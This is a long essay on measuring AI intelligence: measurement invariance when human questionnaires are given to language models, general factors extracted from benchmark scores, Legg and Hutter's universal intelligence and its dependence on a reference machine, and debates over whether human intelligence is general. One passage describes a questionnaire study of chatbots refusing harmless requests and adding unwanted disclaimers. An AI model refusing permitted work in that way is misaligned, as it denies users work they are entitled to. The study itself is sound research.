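Measurement invariance also has weaker forms. Configural invariance means that the same items cluster together in both groups. Metric invariance also requires the loadings to match, and scalar invariance requires the intercepts to match as well. Comparing GPT-5 with an educated adult is a direct comparison of a model's scores with a person's. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) holds that such comparisons can't be interpreted until researchers have demonstrated scalar invariance or its equivalent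 for ranked answers.

Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait. One of them, Olawale Salaudeen, also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*.

### Human questionnaires given to models

Most researchers who have checked for invariance in language models used personality or attitude questionnaires. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times and compared its answers with those of 470 people. One item, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, is supposed to reflect open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in people and 0.25 in GPT-4. Squaring those loadings shows that open-mindedness accounted for about 36% of the variation in people's answers to the item and about 6% in GPT-4's.

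That is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 100 sets of answers came from one model. If a psychologist questioned one person on 100 days, the answers probably wouldn't show the usual personality traits either, since those traits describe differences between people. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating one model as a population is debatable.

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), Meyer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing 56 models with one another on 29 questionnaires and behavioural tasks. They used the fact that many questionnaires ask about a trait in opposite directions. An anxious person tends to agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Someone who agrees with both is probably just inclined to agree.

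In *GYROval* (2026), people's average answers to the two kinds of item were negatively correlated, as they should be (−0.69 to −0.82), but the models' were positively correlated (+0.61 to +0.81). Response bias, such as a habit of agreeing, accounted for 81–90% of the variance in the models' answers and 9–16% in people's. A model's "personality" score on such a questionnaire therefore mostly reflects a habit of picking one end of the scale.

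*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects that researchers should not demand invariance of models, because they often fail to find it even between human groups, such as people from different cultures. They do often fail to find it, but that is also a reason to be careful when comparing cultures. And a correlation that changes from about −0.75 in people to about +0.7 in models is unlike the usual differences between cultures.

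Some models look more human when they play particular people. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), researchers gave models information about real individuals and had them answer a personality questionnaire as those individuals. With demographic details alone, two of four models showed configural invariance, which is only the weakest level of invariance, and the other two did so only after the researchers removed items. Even if a model answers convincingly as a particular person, that doesn't mean it has that person's personality.

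Even a model that answers consistently may not behave as its answers suggest. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They also had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advise on moral dilemmas. Small changes in wording had little effect on the questionnaire answers, though reversing the order of the options had a much larger one. But the questionnaire scores did not match the models' behaviour in the practical tasks. On sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models that scored as less biased on the questionnaires tended to show more bias in the tasks.

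### How far this applies to ability tests

These results only partly apply to ability tests. A habit of agreeing can dominate the score on a personality test, where items have no right answer, but it produces mistakes on a mathematics exam. An ability test also samples what a model can do, whereas a questionnaire asks the model to describe itself, so the mismatch that Jung and colleagues found is less of a worry. But a model can score highly on an ability test in a way no human could, and its score then doesn't mean the same thing as a human's.

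The closest evidence comes from *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 54 openly available models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published data on people. The models repeated nine-digit strings correctly 75% of the time, against 33% for people, but repeated three digits backwards correctly only 61% of the time, against 96% for people. This combination would be very unusual in a person. The models do well at forward repetition because the digits stay in the prompt and can be copied, while a person has to remember them.

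*A Definition of AGI* has a similar subtest, in which the system reads a short list of words and numbers and repeats it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both received full marks for working memory with text. One can call a prompt a kind of working memory, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but the list stays in the prompt while the model repeats it, and nobody would call it a memory test if a person could keep looking at the list.

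Hou and colleagues also checked whether the usual categories of human ability apply to models. They sorted their tasks into five groups, including working memory, episodic memory and social reasoning. If the groups reflected real abilities in models, a model's scores on the other tasks in a group should help predict its score on the remaining one. Adding those scores to a more general prediction reduced the error by about 3%, which could easily have been chance. The researchers tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and about 15% did at least as well. In simulations, the method usually detected groupings as strong as those found in people.

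This does not show that the ten domains of *A Definition of AGI* are wrong for machines, since Hou and colleagues used different tasks and groups. They also did not test people on the text versions, or test any of the leading closed models. In one comparison of larger systems, only nine models had 27 billion parameters or more, and several of the differences from humans shrank in those nine. But the result raises a difficulty for Hendrycks and colleagues. They do not use the human weights because the correlations behind them may not hold in AI systems, but their division into domains also comes from correlations in people.

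The difficulty goes away if 57% means only that GPT-5 earned 57 of the 100 points these tasks offer, since that claim doesn't require invariance. But then the tasks can no longer stand in for others. A psychologist can learn a lot about a person from an hour of testing because, in people, the tested abilities correlate with many untested ones. To find out whether GPT-5 can do a task that is not on the list, someone may have to test it on that task.

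### Tests designed for machines

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop using human tests on AI and identify which traits distinguish one AI system from another. Some human traits, such as anxiety, may be meaningless in a model, and some useful traits of models may have no human counterpart. Researchers can also do experiments on models that would be impossible on people, such as controlling everything a model has learned or asking it the same question a thousand times without it remembering earlier attempts. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) propose profiles of traits such as how well a system's confidence matches its accuracy and how easily a user can talk it into a false belief.

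A test designed for machines doesn't necessarily measure anything useful. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about things that chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. The answers of 25 models fell into five stable clusters, and the questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal checks. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' actual writing, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models' descriptions of themselves. Wordiness was a partial exception, at 0.40. As with the human questionnaires, the fault may lie in asking models to describe themselves, which an ability test would not do.

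A simpler objection to using only tests designed for machines is that many definitions of AGI, including this one, compare AI with humans, and checking that comparison requires testing both on something they have in common. A profile of how easily users mislead various models might show that one model is better than another, but not that either matches a well-educated adult. Sühr and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a claim about a trait with a clear human counterpart, such as intelligence, needs strong correlations with indicators of the human trait.

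Tests built from the differences between AI systems would also depend on which systems existed at the time, a dependence Hendrycks and colleagues tried to avoid. Factor analysis would miss an ability that every system lacks, just as it misses one that every person has. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. A psychologist studying only models like these would have found no differences in that ability and would have had no reason to list it.

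## The general factor found in AI benchmark scores

The ten domains of *A Definition of AGI* come from studies of people. Other researchers have applied the same statistical methods to AI models, treating each model as a person who has taken a series of tests. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest, so a single number captures most of the differences between them. Psychologists call the corresponding dimension in people the general factor, or *g*, and some identify it with general intelligence. Finding a similar factor in AI scores does not by itself show that AI models have general intelligence.

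### How to extract a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, and proposed that one general ability contributed to them all. For each test:

score = loading × general factor + remainder

Each person or AI model has one value of the general factor. A test's loading is how strongly its score depends on that factor, and the rest of the score reflects luck and any skill that only that test needs. *AI Cartography* (2026) contrasts this factor model with what it calls the naive assumption of many leaderboards, that each benchmark measures an unrelated ability.

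Suppose that a hundred models take tests in law, algebra and programming, and that every pair of tests correlates at 0.8:

| | Law | Algebra | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Algebra | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Programming | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

Rescaling the scores so that each test has a variance of 1 gives a total variance of 3. The first principal component is the weighted combination of the three scores that varies most from model to model, and statisticians call its variance an eigenvalue. Here the tests get equal weights, and the eigenvalue is the sum of any row of the correlation matrix, 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. The first component carries 2.6/3, or 87%, of the variance. The other two components have eigenvalues of 0.2 each.

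With so few tests, a large first component is easy to get. It would still account for 53% of the variance if the tests correlated at only 0.3, and 33% if they didn't correlate at all. As *One Capability or Many?* (2026) explains, a principal component also absorbs noise from individual benchmarks. Factor analysis counts only the variance that the tests share, and by that measure the general factor would account for 80% in the example.

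Neither calculation shows why the tests correlate. Larger towns tend to have more churches, dentists and burglaries, so the first component of those three counts would measure population. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical summary of scores, from psychological *g*, a real capacity that causes them. Studies of AI models have found psychometric *g*.

Finding a general factor also doesn't show how able the group is. Psychologists have found one in dogs, deer and orangutans. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, relay Arthur Jensen's point that nobody can find *g* by studying one person, because it consists of differences between people. They still propose to define AGI by analogy with *g*, as the variance shared by AI systems' scores on diverse tasks. They accept that AGI in this sense may exist among weak systems. AGI so defined would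 also disappear if every system became equally good at everything, which is an odd consequence for a definition of AGI.

### General factors among AI models

Burnell and colleagues' *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) was the first study of this kind on language models. It found three correlated factors, which the researchers labelled comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The statistical fit was poor by the usual standards, perhaps because the study included only 29 language models.

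Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 language models from a public leaderboard and discarded near-copies until 591 remained. They expected to find four of the broad abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory beneath a general factor. That factor model failed, and they settled on a general factor plus one smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people.

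Part of that gap exists because the scores were unusually reliable, since models don't get tired and half the tests had 300 questions or more. On the six shortest tests the average correlation fell to 0.63, which is still higher than in people. None of the twelve tests measured spatial ability, and tests that cover a narrow range of abilities tend to produce a stronger factor.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor in ten standard benchmarks, and treats this as a limitation of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. The results so far look like this:

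| Study | Models | Tests | Variance due to largest factor | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% | Reasoning (31%) and language modelling (17%) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | Knowledge and reading |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | None |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% | None confirmed |

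The last figure is a principal component, so it is a little flattering compared with the others.

The research group Epoch AI built its Epoch Capabilities Index on these correlations, combining 41 benchmarks into one scale of "general capability". Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is from the scores of models that have taken several of them, and a model gets a higher score for doing well on harder ones. This allows comparisons between models released years apart, even after the older benchmarks have become too easy to be useful. In a separate analysis, Epoch found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

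Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component explains about half the variance in the data behind the index. The second component, which is barely distinguishable from noise, favours models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague who saw the list of benchmarks said "it's Claude", and the five models that scored highest on the component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

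### How benchmarks and training can create the factor

People choose benchmarks because they think the tasks take intelligence, or because customers want the tasks done. Developers then build models to do well on them. A developer with more money, data and skill can raise most of the scores at once, so models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on others. Researchers then extract a common factor from the scores and call it general intelligence. Like Boring, they define intelligence as what the tests measure, but without his caution. All of this could happen even if no model had a general ability.

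If playing chess, translating Welsh and reading X-rays each required a separate program, a rich company could put three excellent programs behind one chat window, while a poor company could afford only bad ones. Across many such companies, scores on the three tasks would correlate strongly, and the general factor would measure the companies' budgets.

Epoch AI calls this possibility the "contingent" world, in which developers have to work on each ability separately. In the opposite, "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. Epoch took Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Claude has since found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the example is out of date. But the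 proof doesn't show whether Claude's mathematics improved along with everything else or because Anthropic worked on it separately.

The choice of tests also determines which factors can appear. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, analysed 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions without labels for what the questions measured. It found two dimensions, general reasoning and safety. Six of the 16 benchmarks tested reasoning and the other ten came from a set of safety tests, so the dimensions roughly matched the kinds of test the researchers had chosen. Ai2 acknowledges that other benchmarks could produce other dimensions.

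The analysis is only partly circular, because it can show that researchers have mislabeled a benchmark. BBQ, a test of social bias that researchers usually count as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with the reasoning dimension and hardly at all with safety. However, the analysis can't reveal an ability that none of the benchmarks tests.

### Size, training data and overlapping skills

A model's size is the most likely equivalent of a town's population. Ilić and Gignac found that parameter count accounted for about a quarter of the differences in general factor scores, with the largest gains below 10 billion parameters. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found an average correlation of 0.64 among 19 difficult language tasks. The average correlation was still 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the performance predicted by each model's size.

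Kearns also argues that the dominant factor in ordinary factor analysis, which carried 72% of the shared variance in his data, is largely a stand-in for size. When he built a model in which size influences abilities, he found two factors of similar strength instead, with 41% and 36%. But he had also converted the scores to a new scale, because accuracy levels off near the top and bottom of a test. Using the new scale without adding size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the change of scale, rather than the addition of size, seems to have split the dominant factor.

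Model size is an alternative to general ability as an explanation of the general factor only if greater size improves each skill separately. Greater size might instead give a model a real general ability, which then raises all its scores.

Release dates also contribute to the general factor, since later models are better at nearly everything. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removing the upward trend over time reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. The component also seems to have weakened as developers began to specialise. It accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. Each of these last two figures comes from only seven models, so the evidence for a decline is tentative.

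Another possible cause is overlapping training data. Developers train their models on much the same textbooks, websites and exam papers. A model that has learned more of this material will do better at both law and algebra, even if nothing inside the model connects the two.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that mental tests could correlate without any general ability, because each test samples many small abilities and the samples overlap. If there are 100 uncorrelated skills and each test draws on 80 of them at random, two tests will share about 64. If every skill counts equally, their scores will correlate at about 64/80, or 0.8. Tests in law, algebra and programming that worked this way would produce the same table of correlations as before, and a first component with 87% of the variance.

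In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out separate but help one another grow. A child who reads well learns more from a mathematics textbook, and the mathematics then helps with science. By adulthood the abilities correlate, although no single ability underlies them all. This would be easier to study in models than in children, because researchers could save copies of many models at several stages of training and check whether the correlations between skills grow.

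Thomson and van der Maas were explaining human test scores, and psychologists still disagree about whether human *g* is a single ability. Since nobody has proved that a single ability underlies people's scores, it would be unfair to require that proof for AI models.

### Intelligence or achievement

Gignac and Szodorai define a system's intelligence as the most it can do on novel problems, and achievement as what it can do after instruction or practice. They describe a student who practised recalling strings of digits for about 250 hours and reached 82 digits, whereas a typical adult manages about seven. In another experiment, people who trained on digits got no better at recalling letters. The practice had built skill at one task without improving memory in general.

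Factor analysis can't distinguish intelligence from achievement. A pupil who revises hard for every exam will do well in every subject, and AI developers similarly prepare their models for many benchmarks. Some have trained models directly on puzzles like Raven's matrices, which psychologists use to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that AI systems had shown achievement, and perhaps expertise, but little intelligence. Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability" to avoid prejudging whether it reflects intelligence or achievement.

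The 2024 verdict needs revising, at least for mathematics. No training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so finding one was success on a novel problem.

Novelty also comes in degrees. Gignac and Szodorai would ideally like test-takers not to know even what type of question to expect. A model that has read much of the internet has probably seen most types of question that people know how to write. If a critic applied the ideal strictly, almost no score on a written test could show that such a model was intelligent.

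### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny that all intelligent beings lie on a single scale. They call AI "strange" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Humans are limited too, since they can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Reducing such a mixture to one number requires choosing weights, and they argue that equally plausible weights would give a very different number.

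If benchmark scores correlate at about 0.8, most reasonable weightings will rank models in much the same order, so the choice of weights matters little for comparing models. It matters far more for comparing a model with a person. GPT-5's score on the test in *A Definition of AGI* could be 74% or 44%, depending on whether academic subjects or memory got extra weight. A general factor extracted from models alone contains no information about where a person would fall on it.

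Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against judging general intelligence from any single test, whether the system passes or fails. For example, an image-recognition program may misidentify a picture after changes too small for people to see, but people fall for optical illusions and nobody thinks they lack general intelligence. The warning is sound for comparing models with people but too strict for comparing models with each other, because a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on others fairly well.

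### Predicting performance on unfamiliar tasks

Researchers could look for a general ability by training a model on one skill and checking whether unrelated skills improve. Improvement would be good evidence for Epoch's deep world, but a lack of improvement would prove little. People who practise recalling digits don't improve at unrelated tasks either, and their test scores still show a general factor.

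Epoch AI suggests a better test, finding an unusual benchmark that is absent from training data and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. A still better test would use many such tasks, drawn at random by outsiders from a broad list. The models compared could differ in size, because if larger models do better at things nobody trained them to do, then size has given them a general ability. But the tasks should not all depend on one basic skill, such as following written instructions, because that skill alone could produce the correlation.

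Existing results fall short of this. Ai2's predictions of whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly were right 79% of the time, against 70% for a method that used only the model's average score on the benchmark. But the unseen questions came from the same 16 benchmarks. Epoch points out that outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. It also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when leading models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of tasks.

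Suppose researchers overcame these problems and found that models' general scores correlated at 0.8 with the benchmarks used to compute them. If the scores also correlated at 0.7 with fifty tasks that no developer had prepared for, the models would differ in something that deserves to be called general ability, whether it was one capacity or many overlapping ones. If that second correlation were only 0.1, the scores would mostly measure how well developers had prepared their models for the familiar benchmarks.

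## Legg and Hutter's mathematical definition of intelligence

A general factor extracted from benchmark scores depends on which benchmarks people chose and which models existed at the time. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to remove both kinds of dependence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence for any agent, whether a fly, a person or a program, without measuring it against humans or other machines. The definition includes every task that a computer could set, so a tester apparently couldn't favour exams over kitchen work by choosing the tasks.

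### The formula

Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that exchanges signals with the agent. The agent sends an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins in each round, and the agent wins a dollar if it guesses the number of heads. Always guessing one head is best if the coins are fair, but an intelligent agent would notice if they were biased and change its guess. Nobody explains the rules to the agent, so it has to work them out from the rewards, as a dog does from treats.

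The definition adds up the agent's success in every environment:

*Υ*(*π*) = sum over all computable environments *μ* of 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- *μ* is an environment. It is computable if a computer could work out the probabilities of its responses.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
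- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A trillion random digits have high complexity.
- *Υ*(*π*) is the agent's universal intelligence.

This is a weighted total like Dhar and colleagues' measure of generality, except that a formula sets the weights. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with 10 bits of complexity has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

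The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is best. An IQ test might ask what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of *k*, and gives 58 for the fifth. An agent in an unfamiliar environment faces the same problem, since many explanations fit what it has seen. With these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns will usually do well.

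*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Some preference for simplicity is hard to avoid, because the weights have to shrink eventually as programs get longer, but they needn't shrink so fast. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimated in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010) that the 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95% of the weight, so a genius who was bad at simple things would score badly. They mention a scheme by the computer scientist Chris Wallace in which the weights fall much more slowly.

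The definition gives sensible results for some simple cases. Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter were less sure about people, but thought they might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses.

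Nobody can calculate an exact score, because the sum has infinitely many terms, and finding even one environment's complexity means checking whether any shorter program would describe it. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify which. Legg and Veness (2011) say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition is "not straightforward".

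Legg and Hutter argued that a definition doesn't have to be a test. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, somebody could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all, and it would be random by definition. Legg and Hutter would rather define the concept well and accept that every test of it is imperfect. Because they don't define intelligence as a test score, a tester can still ask whether a test measures the right thing. They would call an enormous table of stored answers intelligent if it performed well across environments, a conclusion Block would reject.

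### The choice of a reference machine

A program's length depends on its programming language. Legg and Hutter therefore had to define complexity relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. For this purpose, choosing a reference machine is much like choosing a programming language.

Suppose that Hill's machine has a very short command for written exams and Marsh's has one for kitchens. An exam program earns the full reward of 1 in the exam environment and nothing in the kitchen, while a cooking robot does the reverse. Ignoring all other environments, their scores are:

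| | Hill's machine | Marsh's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the exam environment | 1 bit (weight 1/2) | 3 bits (weight 1/8) |
| Length of the kitchen environment | 3 bits (weight 1/8) | 1 bit (weight 1/2) |
| Score of the exam program | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Score of the cooking robot | 1/8 | 1/2 |

The exam program is four times as intelligent as the robot on Hill's machine but only a quarter as intelligent as the robot on Marsh's, even though the agents and the formula are the same.

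Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they took some comfort from a theorem that switching machines changes complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. In the example, no environment's length changes by more than two bits. Two bits hardly matter in the complexity of a long file, but here they change a weight by a factor of four. A difference of 100 bits could change it by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents, but they didn't prove it.

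Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum possible on that machine. Such a machine gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does what the favoured agent would do, and gives no reward after the first departure. If the favoured agent does nothing, any agent that acts in this environment loses all later reward.

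The best agent can also score near the bottom. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same reference machine as AIXI does. But a tester can work out AIXI's first action and build an environment where that action leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to the full reward. If the test's reference machine gives this environment 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter concluded that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective".

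Without weights, a tester could call one agent more intelligent than another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent beats another by this standard if the list includes all computable environments, because whenever two agents act differently, there is an environment that rewards what one of them does at that point and punishes the other. To rank them, somebody has to decide which environments matter more.

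The machines in these proofs look contrived, so one could reply that the definition should require a natural machine. In one attempt to define natural machines, Markus Müller imagined universal machines imitating one another at random, with shorter imitation programs more likely. The machines that came up most often could count as natural if the process settled into a stable pattern, but Müller found that no such pattern exists.

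Another suggestion is to allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short programs. Leike and Hutter object that this only replaces the choice of machine with the choice of a standard machine. Their figures also suggest that the rule would be least effective against machines rigged in favour of very simple agents, such as the one that does nothing, because the simpler the favoured agent, the shorter the program needed to imitate the rigged machine.

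These proofs concern the worst case, so they don't show that two ordinary programming languages would rank serious AI systems very differently. Rigging the reference machine would also be harder to hide than choosing a convenient set of exams, because anyone who read the machine's specification could see a one-bit command for kitchens. But the formula doesn't resolve the dispute between Hill and Marsh, since each can choose a machine that reflects their own preference.

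### Tests based on the definition

Hernández-Orallo had already built a written test on related ideas in the late 1990s. People had to continue sequences of letters, with difficulty set by a computable measure of complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9, while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, which continues with d, has 14. People's scores correlated highly with their results on an ordinary IQ test. But in 2003 Pritika Sanghi and Dowe showed that a fairly simple program could do reasonably well on IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the letter test covered at most a part of intelligence.

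In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe set out to turn Legg and Hutter's definition into a test that people, animals and machines could all take. Many environments in the original definition are useless for this purpose, for instance because they give the same reward whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore required that an agent's actions always be able to affect its later rewards. They also let rewards range from −1 to 1 and used only environments in which an agent acting at random averages zero. To make complexity computable, they counted the time an environment takes to respond as well as the length of its program, and limited the number of rounds.

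They called the result an anytime test because an examiner can stop it at any moment and get a rough score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test begins with the simplest environments and very little time in each, perhaps a microsecond, since the examiner may not know whether the agent is fast or slow. The environments get harder when the agent succeeds and easier when it fails, and the agent gradually gets more time. It never sees the same environment twice, so it can't succeed by memorising one. As with Legg and Hutter's definition, somebody has to choose the reference machine.

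Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a simplified version of the test that did not adapt to the player on 20 people from a university department. Each exercise had between three and nine coloured squares. Two symbols, which the researchers called Good and Evil, moved among the squares in repeating patterns. Good left positive rewards and Evil left negative ones, and players had to work out which symbol was Good and follow it. The researchers gave the same test to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns how much reward each action brings in each situation. Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

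The comparison somewhat favoured Q-learning. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings to find the best one for Q-learning in this kind of environment. They had also simplified the environments so that Good and Evil never reacted to what the player did. But they did not think these advantages fully explained the result. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and concluded that the test was probably not general enough.

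That conclusion was reasonable, because a test that can't tell people from Q-learning provides almost no evidence about anything else. But it also meant judging the test by an answer the researchers already had, and using humans as the standard, which Legg and Hutter had wanted to avoid. Someone who strictly followed their definition could have accepted the scores, since Legg and Hutter had warned that people might not do especially well. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues proposed giving more weight to environments that involve other agents and accumulated knowledge, where the full potential of intelligence could be seen. These weights may well be better, but people would then do well partly because the researchers had chosen weights that suited them.

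### AGI relative to a distribution of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* generalises this dependence on weights. It argues that calling a system AGI has no meaning until the claimant specifies a family of tasks, the probability of drawing each one, a measure of performance and a limit on resources such as time and computing power. Without these, strong claims about AGI are "not false but undefined". Legg and Hutter's definition specifies most of them once someone chooses the reference machine. Chen and colleagues specify less when they claim that AGI has arrived. They name areas such as mathematics and science without saying how much each counts.

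"Undefined" is a bit strong, because people can call a runner fast without naming a distance or a set of rivals, and others usually understand from context. But context can't settle a dispute about AGI when the two sides disagree about which tasks should count.

*The Relativity of AGI* also reports a proof that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can make a system lose its status as AGI. How much this matters depends on what counts as a small change. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a tester shifts 1% of the probability to other tasks, the average score can't change by more than 0.01, so only a borderline system could lose its status. If a small change means slightly altering every task, the score could fall much further, because a system that solves problems in one wording might fail them all in another.

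Another of its results is that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent is AGI. A tester can still gather good evidence about a particular system, just as people can know that a particular program will finish even though no method can determine this for every program.

### Bennett's objection

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, finds a different gap in Legg and Hutter's definition. Software *f*<sub>1</sub> runs on hardware *f*<sub>2</sub>, and the environment *f*<sub>3</sub> determines whether it succeeds. Success therefore depends on *f*<sub>3</sub>(*f*<sub>2</sub>(*f*<sub>1</sub>)), so changing the hardware or the environment can turn success into failure. If someone swaps the wires that turn a robot left and right, the robot will crash even though its software is unchanged. Bennett calls the idea that software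 has intelligence by itself "computational dualism", after René Descartes, who thought a gland in the brain connected the mind to the body. He makes the same objection to François Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system learns new skills.

Bennett is right that software has no score until something runs it. A tester can partly answer this objection by testing a complete system, including its hardware and harness, and making claims only about that system. But the tester still has to choose the environments and a measure of their complexity, and that measure also depends on an interpreter.

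Bennett's alternative considers software, body and environment together. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete all the tasks the other can, and more. This comparison uses no weights, so nobody can reverse it by choosing different ones. It also leaves many pairs of systems unranked, such as the exam program and the cooking robot, because each can do something the other can't. Bennett still uses a human standard to define AGI, requiring a system to adapt at least as generally as a human scientist.

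### Whether humans are general

Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, think this standard is a mistake. They say that calling human intelligence general is circular, because people who do so define generality in human terms and then treat humans as the model of it. On their view, evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and people feel general because they can't see what they are missing. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer can easily beat him, so they say he is good at chess only by human standards. They also mention echolocation, which some animals do far better than people.

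Carlsen's losses to computers show a limit on the depth of human ability at chess, but they are weak evidence of a limit on the breadth of human abilities. Someone who plays chess badly, cooks, argues about politics and could learn Welsh has a wide range of abilities even if a machine does each of these better. Echolocation is a better example of a limit on breadth, though some blind people learn a rough form of it by clicking their tongues.

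Goldfeder and colleagues report objections from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk. Both say the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

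Hassabis and Musk are right that "general" need not mean "universal", just as a general hospital need not treat animals. But the ability to learn anything with unlimited time and memory is too low a standard, because a cheap laptop with unlimited memory could meet it by trying one program after another until one fitted the data. Legg and Hutter similarly observed in 2007 that solving a problem in the very long run might take little intelligence, because trying a vast number of solutions might eventually work. People are impressive because they learn many things quickly from little experience, and only a test with limits on time and data can measure that.

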